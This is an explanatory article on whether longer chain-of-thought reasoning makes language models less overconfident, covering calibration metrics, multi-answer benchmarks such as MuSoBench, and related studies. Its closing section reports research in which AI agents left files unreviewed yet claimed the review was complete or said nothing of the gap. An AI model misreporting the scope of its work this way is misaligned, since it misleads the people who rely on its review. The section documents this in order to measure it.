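# Does longer reasoning with self-reflection make language models less overconfident?

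## Reasoning traces, stated confidence and coverage of answers

Most current large language models can write out some reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can range from a few lines to thousands of words in which the model tries an approach, drops it, tries another and goes back over its result. The simplest way to find out how far to trust the answer is to ask the model how likely it is to be right, but models tend to give high numbers for wrong answers too. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) treat this overconfidence as a persistent weakness of language models.

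Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning reduces overconfidence, and both answers are plausible. A longer trace gives the model more chances to find a mistake or a rival answer, and a serious rival is a reason to lower its stated confidence. But the model can also use the extra length to support its first idea. If that idea is wrong and the next two thousand words defend it, the model states its confidence after arguing only one side. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that people sometimes become unjustifiably more confident after going over their own reasoning, and that reasoning models could have the same problem.

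A model's confidence can both rise and fall within one reasoning trace. Yoon and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer. They cut the model's reasoning short at successive points and recorded its answer and confidence each time. The answer never changed. Confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact (Cleisthenes created the council of 500), fell when it considered Pericles as an alternative, rose again once it had rejected Pericles, and peaked after a last check. The high final confidence was justified here, but the same steps around a wrong answer could have left the model more confident in its error than a quick guess would have.

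### Short and long chains of thought

A short chain of thought is the brief, mostly linear reasoning that an ordinary model usually writes when a user tells it to think step by step. A long chain of thought is an extended trace in which the model tries alternatives, backtracks and checks its work. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference precisely by treating a trace as a sequence of logical steps. In a short chain, the number of steps stays under a low limit, each step leads only to the next, and no step repeats. A long chain has a much higher limit, can branch from one step into several, and can return to an earlier step and continue differently from there.

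A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering, often through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family, have both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. A user gets Qwen3's non-thinking mode by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's response.

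A thinking budget is any limit or setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Researchers with access to the trace can impose one through budget forcing, which *s1* (2025) introduced and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model moves on to its answer. To prolong it, they block that marker whenever the model would generate it and append the word "Wait" instead, so the model keeps reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses one variant that adds "Wait" a fixed number of times and another that keeps adding it until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens.

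Users of commercial models have looser control over reasoning length. OpenAI offers an effort setting with values from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, describes thinking as adaptive, meaning that the user can set an effort level and the model then determines for each request whether to think and for how long. A forced budget treats every question the same, but under an effort setting the model may think longest about the questions that are hardest for it, which it is also most likely to get wrong. A simple correlation between reasoning length and overconfidence would then partly reflect question difficulty.

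Reflection is going back over an answer already reached, and self-revision is reflection that changes the answer. To count reflections, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, use a second language model to mark every line of a trace that contains a candidate answer, and define reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. They call a reflection confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays exactly the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. In the remaining cases, self-revision replaces a wrong answer with a different wrong answer, or a right answer with a wrong one.

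### Length, exploration, revision and training

"Longer reasoning" can refer to four different variables:

- length, the amount of text in the trace;
- exploration, how many different approaches or candidate answers the trace considers;
- revision, whether going back over the work changes anything;
- training, what the model's developers rewarded before anyone asked it the question.

Length, exploration and revision are properties of a trace that correspond roughly to the conditions Chen and colleagues relax. A trace can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a model that has to list every workable timetable for a school could write ten thousand words rechecking the same three timetables. That trace would be long and contain plenty of reflection, but its search would be as narrow as that of a fifty-word trace. In another trace, the model could consider ten timetables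 in a few hundred words without rechecking any of them.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, show one way to measure the length, review and structure of reasoning traces separately. They measure length as the number of characters in the trace. A language model labels each chunk as either progress, which produces something later steps rely on, or review, which checks, restates or rewinds existing material. The review ratio is the share of characters in review chunks. To measure structure, another model turns the trace into a graph of steps, and the failed-step fraction is the number of steps in abandoned branches divided by the total number of steps. None of these measures is exactly a count of self-revisions, since a review chunk may change nothing. To account for question difficulty, Feng and colleagues sample 16 traces for each question and compare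 traces only with others for the same question.

Many experiments change several of the four variables at once. Appending "Wait" adds length and also prompts the model to review, as Feng and colleagues note. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from the same base changes the training, which in turn changes the length, exploration and revision. Switching one Qwen3 model between its modes keeps the training constant, but length, exploration and revision still change together. Studies that disagree about "longer reasoning" may therefore have tested different things.

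### Three ways to read a model's confidence

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a reasoning model's output into three parts: a reasoning trace $r$, an answer $a$ and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The stated confidence $c$ is the probability of being right that the model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. Mei and colleagues' basic prompt asks for a number between 0 and 100, while Yoon and colleagues offer ten bands from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Most research on the confidence of reasoning models uses stated confidence because it needs no access to the inside of the model, and so works for commercial systems that reveal only their text.

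With access to the model's internal numbers, a researcher can compute the answer-token probability instead. At every point in a text the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the method reads off the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so a common choice is the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j\right)^{1/m}$$

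where $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th of $m$ answer tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. Each $p_j$ is conditional on all the text before it, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stress that the same answer therefore gets a different score after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a probability. A reasoning trace is a great deal of preceding text, and it usually ends by announcing the answer, so a high score at that point may show little more than that the model is copying its own conclusion.

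To measure agreement, the researcher samples many separate attempts at the same question and takes the share that reach the same answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence as $f^*/n$, where $f^*$ is the number of times the most common answer appears in $n$ attempts, so 24 matching answers out of 32 give 0.75. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes $n$ times as much computation as a single attempt, and a model can make the same mistake every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), which sorts the methods into much the same three groups, also notes that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

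These methods measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different amounts of noise. Agreement depends on how much the answer varies across traces, while answer-token probability after a trace depends on that trace alone. A model could give a different answer in each of ten attempts and still assign each one a token probability close to 1. Stated confidence could fall anywhere in between and need not match either.

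### Measuring the match

A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence always equals its chance of being right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Real models fall short of this, and the usual metrics measure the shortfall in different ways. For a model that answers $N$ questions, let $c_i$ be its confidence on question $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

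The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus average performance:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative one means it is underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width. Within each band it takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy, and then it averages the distances, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

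$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without bands. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

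$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the model gave every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. Unlike AUROC, ECE and the Brier score are better when they are lower.

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A's stated confidence is 90% on every question. Model B's is 90% on five questions, all of which it gets right, and 50% on the other five, of which it gets one right.

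| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 |

For model A, all ten answers sit in one band, so the gap and the ECE are both 0.90 − 0.60. Its Brier score averages $0.1^2$ for each of the six right answers and $0.9^2$ for each of the four wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Model B's answers fall in two bands of five. It is underconfident by 0.10 in the upper band and overconfident by 0.30 in the lower one, so its ECE is the average of 0.10 and 0.30. Its Brier score averages five terms of $0.1^2$ and five of $0.5^2$. Pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in the other 4. Ties count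 as half, so the AUROC is 22/24.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If model A stated 60% every time instead of 90%, its gap and its ECE would both drop to zero, but its confidence would still be the same for every answer. Wang and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for reporting AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It would be 0.24 for the 60% version of model A, which is better than the original's 0.33 but still much worse than model B's score.

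### Why ECE is never smaller than the gap

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence band, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero ECE can therefore reflect a mix of both. A lower ECE alone does not show that a model became less overconfident, because the improvement could have come from bands where it was underconfident.

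The two measures do have a fixed relation, though. Adding up the signed differences over all bands, with the same weights as in ECE, gives back the overall gap. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\text{gap}| = \left|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)\right| \le \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

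The two sides are equal when no band errs in the opposite direction from the others, as in model A. In model B, the underconfident band's error cancels part of the overconfident band's error, so the gap is 0.10, half the ECE.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proved the same bound using separate measures of overconfidence and underconfidence. They define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the average of one minus confidence on right answers. Their theorem weights the first by the share of wrong answers and the second by the share of right ones, and shows that the absolute difference between the two never exceeds the ECE. The difference itself equals the gap. For model B, it is 0.5 × 0.4 minus 0.167 × 0.6, or 0.10. A model with an ECE of 0.05 therefore has an average confidence within five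 points of its accuracy, but a large ECE, such as 0.40, doesn't show whether average confidence is above or below accuracy.

### A smaller gap without more caution

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can shrink because accuracy rises or because stated confidence falls. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question, and longer reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the ECE falls with it, although the model's stated confidence has not changed. Model B reaches the same gap of 0.10 because it states lower confidence on average than model A, while being no more accurate.

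Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general case in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. At a constant confidence $q$ and an accuracy $a$ below it, ECE is $q - a$, and the Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$, which falls as accuracy rises whenever $q$ is above one half. In the example, the Brier score drops from 0.33 to 0.17. This is a serious problem for research on long chains of thought, because extended reasoning often makes models more accurate, and a better calibration score may then be no evidence of greater caution.

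Yang and colleagues propose ways to hold accuracy fixed. One is to reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer counts twice. The model that always states 90% then has a gap of 0.30 again, so its apparent improvement disappears. Another is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This is stricter, but it discards every question where longer reasoning changed whether the answer was right, and those may be the most interesting ones. A cruder check, which needs no reweighting, is to compare average confidence on wrong answers alone. For the model that always states 90%, that average is 0.90 at either level of accuracy.

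### When a task has many correct answers

Accuracy assumes one right answer per question. Some tasks ask for all of them, and there a model can be overconfident without writing anything false, because it has stopped looking too soon. The natural measure of performance is answer coverage, the share of all correct answers that the model finds:

$$\text{answer coverage} = \frac{|\text{answers given} \cap \text{correct answers}|}{|\text{correct answers}|}$$

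Answer coverage is the share of a problem's correct answers that a model lists. It is the same as recall and differs from precision, which is the share of the listed answers that are correct. If a problem has 20 correct answers and a model lists five, four of them correct, its precision is 0.80 and its answer coverage is 0.20. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use coverage in place of accuracy. They call a model overconfident when its confidence exceeds its coverage, and they compute ECE with the average coverage in each confidence band. If the model in the example stated 90% confidence, the gap would be 0.90 minus 0.20, or 0.70.

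Methods for measuring confidence in single answers carry over only partly to lists. A stated confidence of 90% has one natural reading for a single answer, but for a list it could mean that each item is probably right, that the list is probably complete, or that the model has found about nine tenths of the answers. Only the last is directly comparable with coverage, so how the researcher words the request matters more than usual. AUROC in its standard form does not apply to coverage because it needs answers that are simply right or wrong. As with accuracy, a coverage gap can shrink because the model finds more or because it claims less.

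Interval coverage is a different measure, used when each question has one true value, such as the length of a river. The model gives a range that it expects to contain the value with, for instance, 90% probability, and interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the ranges. If only six of ten such ranges contain the true value, the model is overconfident, because its ranges are too narrow. It could fix that by widening every range, without learning anything about rivers. A model can also raise its answer coverage without solving the task. If a task asks for every subset of some numbers that adds up to a given target, a model could list all the subsets and reach a coverage of 1. Its precision would then be very low, so answer coverage has to be read together with precision.

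## Tests that ask for every correct answer

Guan and colleagues built a benchmark, MuSoBench, to measure overconfidence on questions with several correct answers and to test whether long chains of thought reduce it. In their opening example, a model must list every dinner that can be made from a fixed set of ingredients. It names a few meals and gives 95% confidence that the list is complete.

Long chains of reasoning reduced overconfidence in all three pairs of models compared, but two of the three long-chain models were still badly overconfident. Because of how the confidence question was worded, it is also unclear how much of the measured overconfidence, if any, was about whether the models had found every correct answer.

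### The benchmark

Computing coverage requires a complete list of right answers, and no such list exists for a task like writing short stories. Guan and colleagues therefore chose two kinds of puzzle for which a program can find every solution.

In the timetabling task, each course comes with a teacher, some permitted time slots and some permitted rooms. No teacher or room can have two courses at once. One of the paper's examples has three courses, each with its own room. Courses 0 and 1 share a teacher. Course 0 can run in slot 3 or 4, course 1 in slot 0 or 4, and course 2, which has a different teacher, in slot 3 or 4. Courses 0 and 1 can't both take slot 4, which leaves three of their four combinations. Each of those works with either slot for course 2, so there are six valid schedules.

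In the subset-sum task, the model gets a set of different whole numbers and has to find every subset that adds up to a target. The problem generator uses the sum of a randomly chosen subset as the target, so at least one solution always exists. For both tasks, an exhaustive backtracking search records every valid solution, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They sorted the problems into levels by the number of solutions (for example, 1 to 50 or 51 to 100), with 100 problems per level. Timetabling has ten levels and subset-sum has seven, for a total of 1,700 problems.

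One subset-sum problem has the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48, and the target 62. Ten numbers have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and exactly five of them add up to 62:

- 14 + 48
- 22 + 40
- 8 + 14 + 40
- 8 + 16 + 38
- 8 + 14 + 18 + 22

Suppose a model lists only the two pairs and states 95% confidence. Its coverage is 2/5, or 0.40, so its overconfidence gap is 0.55. But its precision is 1 because both pairs are right, so it would be slightly underconfident if measured against precision.

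### Short chains against long chains

Each of the three pairs has one model that writes short chains of thought and one that writes long ones: Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking and thinking modes; DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1; and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini. All six got the same instruction to write out every solution without abbreviating, and the short-chain models were also told to think step by step. After answering, each model got a second prompt to rate its confidence "in the proposed answer" from 0 to 100.

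On timetabling, every short-chain model had an ECE above 78%, measured against coverage. The long-chain models' ECE was at least 18.28% lower (Guan and colleagues don't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points). Of the long-chain models, the closed one, o4-mini, had an ECE below 10%, while the two open ones were above 56%.

The DeepSeek and OpenAI pairs differ in training as well as in length of reasoning. Guan and colleagues defend the comparison as one between whole paradigms as people use them, which is reasonable for someone choosing a model. The Qwen pair keeps the model the same, and its results improved with thinking mode on, but Qwen3-8B in that mode still covered only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 77%.

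Since the gap is never larger than the ECE, Qwen's average confidence in thinking mode was at most 87%. In non-thinking mode, the ECE must have been at least 94% under either reading of the 18.28%, and average confidence must have been about as high or higher. Thinking mode therefore lowered Qwen's average confidence by roughly seven points or more, but Qwen was still nearly 90% confident in lists that contained, on average, a tenth of the right answers.

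A smaller experiment gave a different result. Guan and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond puzzles by running the Qwen pair on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of creative requests that scores, among other things, how useful a set of responses is. Usefulness rose from 41.1% with short chains to 48.3% with long ones, and the ECE fell from 53.9% to 47.3%. If Qwen was overconfident in every band, its average confidence is the sum of usefulness and ECE, which was 95.0% with short chains and 95.7% with long ones. In that case, the ECE fell because the responses were more useful, not because Qwen was less confident.

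### Length, difficulty and reflection

In the long-chain results, stated confidence was lower when traces were longer. Guan and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning leads models to assess themselves more cautiously, but differences in problem difficulty could also explain the correlation.

Guan and colleagues grade the benchmark by the number of solutions and treat problems with more solutions as more complex. In the October 2025 version, they wrote at one point that a more complex problem has a "much smaller" solution space, but they corrected this to "a bigger solution space" in the AAAI-26 conference version. With that correction, the result makes sense. As the number of solutions grew, the long-chain models lowered their confidence, while the short-chain models stayed highly confident even though their coverage dropped sharply. Part of that drop follows from the number of solutions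 itself, because a model that always stops after five correct answers covers half of the solutions when there are ten but only a twentieth when there are a hundred.

A stronger test keeps the model and the problem the same and varies only the amount of reflection. Guan and colleagues let a long-chain model reflect for a set number of rounds, inserted the marker that ends the thinking phase, and recorded the model's list of answers and its confidence. With more rounds, coverage rose and confidence fell. Differences in training or problem difficulty can't explain this result, so it is the paper's best evidence that extended reasoning itself reduces overconfidence. But the test doesn't separate reflection from search, because a model can use an extra round to look for new solutions as well as to check old ones.

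Adding the cue "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the short-chain models' first answer raised both precision and coverage. According to the main text, overconfidence also dropped slightly, but the appendix shows that calibration improved on timetabling and not on subset-sum. Because the cue suggests that the list may be incomplete, a model that then states lower confidence may only be responding to that suggestion.

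Guan and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is, varied the wording but hardly changed coverage, confidence or ECE.

### Combining 32 attempts

Repeated attempts increased coverage the most. Guan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode 32 times on each problem and combined the attempts in two ways. One method keeps the attempt with the median stated confidence. The other, which they call voting, pools the distinct answers from all 32 lists and weights confidence by how often each answer appears.

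| Task and method | Precision | Answer coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabling, one attempt | 54.9% | 10.0% | 77.2% |
| Timetabling, median confidence | 59.1% | 19.8% | 81.1% |
| Timetabling, voting | 74.0% | 49.6% | 64.3% |
| Subset-sum, one attempt | 86.0% | 21.2% | 68.3% |
| Subset-sum, median confidence | 92.1% | 33.3% | 71.7% |
| Subset-sum, voting | 72.8% | 51.4% | 65.4% |

Voting multiplied timetabling coverage by five, so the model could produce far more valid schedules than it listed in any one attempt. Its 10% coverage without voting was therefore not simply due to an inability to find the rest.

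Two other results are odd. Selecting the attempt with the median confidence nearly doubled timetabling coverage, although this rule doesn't use the list's length or quality. Pooling 32 lists also raised timetabling precision, although one would expect it to combine the mistakes from every list, as it seems to have done on subset-sum. Both results would make sense if many single attempts ended without a usable list. Guan and colleagues capped each response at 20,480 tokens, which had to include a long trace and possibly dozens of full timetables. They don't report how often responses reached the cap. If this happened often, some of the low coverage came from running out of tokens rather than ending the search early.

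The ECE that remains after voting is also probably not all overconfidence. If every confidence band were overconfident, the ECE would equal average confidence minus average coverage, which on timetabling is at most 50.4 points (100% minus 49.6%). The ECE there is 64.3%, so at least some bands must have been underconfident. The same holds for subset-sum.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show how measuring confidence by agreement can underrate a right answer when a question has several. Suppose a model is asked 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug, and it answers acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and something wrong twice. An agreement measure gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3 (6 of 20), even though it is a right answer. The attempts spread more thinly as the number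 of right answers grows. A valid timetable that turns up in 3 of 32 attempts would get a low weight for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They asked for only one answer each time, so the study doesn't test completeness, but it shows that two measures of confidence change very differently as the number of right answers grows. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on questions with six. Confidence measured by agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, going from nearly calibrated to underconfident by 26 points. Stated confidence fell only slightly, from 94.8% to 92.3%, and remained far above accuracy.

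### Confidence in the list or in its completeness

MuSoBench's instructions require all solutions, but the confidence prompt refers only to "the proposed answer", so a model's stated confidence could be about whether the list is complete or whether the items on it are correct. If it is about whether the items are correct, a model that lists two correct pairs in the example with the target 62 would be right to state 95%.

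The Qwen results on subset-sum fit the second reading surprisingly well. With a single attempt, coverage was 21.2% and ECE was 68.3%, so average confidence was at most 89.6%, while precision was 86.0%. That confidence was only a few points too high on average as a judgement about whether the listed subsets were correct, but as much as 68 points too high as a judgement about whether the list was complete. The wording matters less on timetabling, where precision was only 54.9% and a confidence near 87% was too high under either reading. Guan and colleagues also define an ECE based on precision, but they draw their conclusions from the one based on coverage.

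All the models got the same question, so the ambiguity affects the comparison between short and long chains less than it affects the measured size of the overconfidence. But because of it, an ECE of 78% can't be read as a 78-point error in the models' confidence that their answers were complete.

There are further ways to define confidence in a set. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train models to give several answers with a separate confidence for each. For questions with several right answers, they define the confidence of the whole set as the chance that at least one answer in it is right:

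$$q_{\text{set}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1 - q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the stated confidence in the $i$-th of $K$ answers. Three possible diagnoses at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$, or about 0.71. A model could be perfectly calibrated by this standard and still leave out most of the right diagnoses.

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps, can judge how complete their search results are. Each task hides the passages of one document, either a Wikipedia article or a survey paper on machine learning. The agent sees only the abstract and writes search queries, and each query returns the passages that are similar enough to it. The researchers measure coverage, the share of the document's passages that the agent has retrieved. They then ask the agent to estimate its coverage, so its confidence and performance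 refer to the same quantity.

The agents found less than half of the material. The best result on Wikipedia was 42.5%, by gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The best on the surveys was 29.2%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Kim and colleagues do not class as a reasoning model. Four of the six models estimated their completeness less accurately than if they had always guessed the average, and all six overestimated it early in the search. The larger reasoning models needed the least correction. This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' result, but it again compares different models rather than one model with more or less reasoning.

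On Wikipedia, gpt-oss-20b's coverage was 30.2% when it saw the complete record of its queries and their results, and 42.5% when it saw each retrieved passage only once. The other models showed the same pattern. The long, repetitive record seems to have hindered the search.

Kim and colleagues correct the estimates afterwards with conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a margin around each new estimate. They compare estimated with true completeness on held-out examples and choose a margin large enough to cover 90% of the errors. If the margin were 25 points, an estimate of 60% would become a range from 35% to 85%. A user who wanted at least half of the material would then let the agent continue, because the range extends below 50%. For every model, the ranges reached the target of containing the true completeness 90% of the time. Wide enough ranges can always reach that target,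 so the correction makes the estimates safer to use but doesn't improve the model's judgment of what it has missed.

### Rechecking a finished list

Guan and colleagues also told models to recheck all their answers and either leave the list unchanged or write out a full corrected one. They compared the lists before and after using three scores. Retention is the share of right answers that the model keeps, correction is the share of wrong answers that it drops, and discovery is the share of all the right answers to the problem that it newly adds.

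| Model | Chain | Timetabling: retention | Correction | Discovery | Subset-sum: retention | Correction | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Short | 43.2% | 65.2% | 0.19% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Long | 53.1% | 81.8% | 2.50% | 75.7% | 93.9% | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Short | 6.8% | 98.9% | 0.01% | 70.4% | 95.1% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 47.6% | 97.5% | 0.86% | 64.0% | 96.6% | 0.70% |
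| gpt-4o-mini | Short | 34.3% | 71.1% | 0.26% | 30.8% | 33.5% | 0.16% |
| o4-mini | Long | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.28% | 45.1% | 99.2% | 3.03% |

Guan and colleagues describe the long-chain models as far more capable of self-correction and discovery. Every long-chain model did beat its partner on discovery, but the best score in the table is 3.03%. On timetabling, Qwen had missed about nine tenths of the schedules and rechecking recovered 2.5% of the total, so its low score can't be explained by a lack of answers left to find. Asking for a recheck is evidently a poor way to complete a list, even with a long-chain model.

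The correction score is flawed because it measures the share of wrong answers removed, with no penalty for removing right ones, so a model that deleted its entire list would score 100%. DeepSeek-V3 came close to doing this on timetabling, where it had the highest correction score in the table (98.9%) but kept only 6.8% of its right answers. The long-chain o4-mini also dropped nine in ten of its right timetables. The scores also don't support the claim that short-chain models have "extremely low" error correction, since four of their six scores are above 65%.

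### The cognitive-rigidity hypothesis

Guan and colleagues propose that models are overconfident because they settle too early on a narrow set of reasoning paths and stop considering others. They call this the cognitive-rigidity hypothesis and look for signs of it inside Qwen3-8B.

Their measure is attention entropy. When a language model produces a token, each of its layers distributes attention over the text so far, giving more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. If $a_j$ is the share that goes to token $j$, the entropy in bits is

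$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

Attention entropy is 0 bits when all attention is on one token and 4 bits when it is spread evenly over 16 tokens. Guan and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that the model has not settled on one option.

They compared the two modes over roughly the first thousand tokens. In the early layers (0 to 10), the entropies soon converged. In the middle layers (15 to 30), which they regard as the core of the reasoning, the long chains had higher entropy. Near the last layer, around layer 35, the short chains had higher entropy. They interpret the long chains' higher entropy in the middle layers as flexibility, and the short chains' higher entropy near the last layer as uncertainty left over from a search that was too narrow.

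The sentence that introduces the paper's results contradicts all of this. It attributes low entropy in the core layers to the paradigms with *reduced* overconfidence, but the figure and the rest of the passage show the opposite. The sentence is most likely a slip, though Guan and colleagues left it unchanged in the AAAI version, and the figure should take precedence.

Even so, the evidence for the hypothesis is thin. It comes from one model with eight billion parameters. Attention entropy measures how widely the model draws on earlier text, not how many solutions it is considering. The model also writes different things in its first thousand tokens in the two modes, since it may already be filling in timetables in a short chain while it is still working out the constraints in a long one. Because high entropy counts as flexibility in one layer and as uncertainty in another, almost any pattern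 could have fitted the hypothesis. Guan and colleagues claim only preliminary support.

Models' written output gives better evidence of narrow search. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on scientific puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the same observations, such as finding every causal graph consistent with a set of experiments. As in MuSoBench, a program lists all the right answers. The researchers request one hypothesis at a time, usually as many times as there are right answers, and measure how many proposals are valid, how many are new, and what share of the right answers the model recovers.

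On causal graphs with six nodes, the five reasoning models recovered between 51% and nearly 100% of the correct answers, while the two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, recovered 7% and 2%. But the advantage shrank on larger problems. When there were 160 correct graphs to find, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered 71%, 72% and 58% of them. Every graph they proposed was valid, but they missed the rest because they kept repeating earlier answers.

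Chen and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that a model proposes the right answer $h$ on any one attempt. The chance that it never does so in $N$ independent attempts is $(1 - p(h))^N$, so with $M$ right answers the expected coverage is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\left(1 - (1 - p(h))^N\right)$$

If a few answers take up most of the probability, additional attempts find few new ones. Suppose there are 100 right answers and ten of them share 99% of the probability. After 100 attempts, the model will on average have found at most 11 answers (those ten, plus $100 \times 0.01$ others), and after 300 attempts at most 13. Guan and colleagues call this narrowness rigidity, but the example assumes nothing about what happens inside the model.

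The experimental results are consistent with the calculation. On the hardest logic puzzles, tripling the number of attempts raised coverage by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but lowered it by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the temperature brought no consistent gain either, as in MuSoBench. Voting helped Qwen far more, perhaps because each of Qwen's 32 attempts was a whole list of answers and a single attempt had covered so few of the correct ones.

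The models also tended to give simple answers. On one set of logic puzzles, none of the seven models found any correct answer with more than three logical operators. Chen and colleagues then asked for answers at each level of complexity in turn, with mixed results. Total coverage rose for four of the seven models, and Grok-4 found 17% of the complex answers, but DeepSeek-R1's coverage fell from 26% to 6%.

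Narrow search can't fully explain incomplete lists, because models also leave out correct answers that they are shown. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with several correct options, so the model doesn't need to search for candidates. Nearly all the models still selected too few options, and the shortfall increased with the number of correct ones.

### Claims of completeness in longer tasks

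The same problem arises when people give models whole research or review tasks. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) tests research agents on requests such as listing every company that meets certain conditions, and calls deciding when to stop perhaps the most critical difficulty. An agent that stops early may also report that it has finished.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often recent models overclaim. They gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, five kinds of file review, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the model's context, and they asked the models to report the scope of their review.

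In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file it was supposed to review. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% included an explicit claim that the review was complete, and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The reviews were misleading in different ways depending on the model. For Claude Opus 5, 59% of incomplete reviews included a claim of full coverage, and all the others disclosed the gap. For Grok-4.6, only 10% included the explicit claim, but 66% didn't mention the gap.

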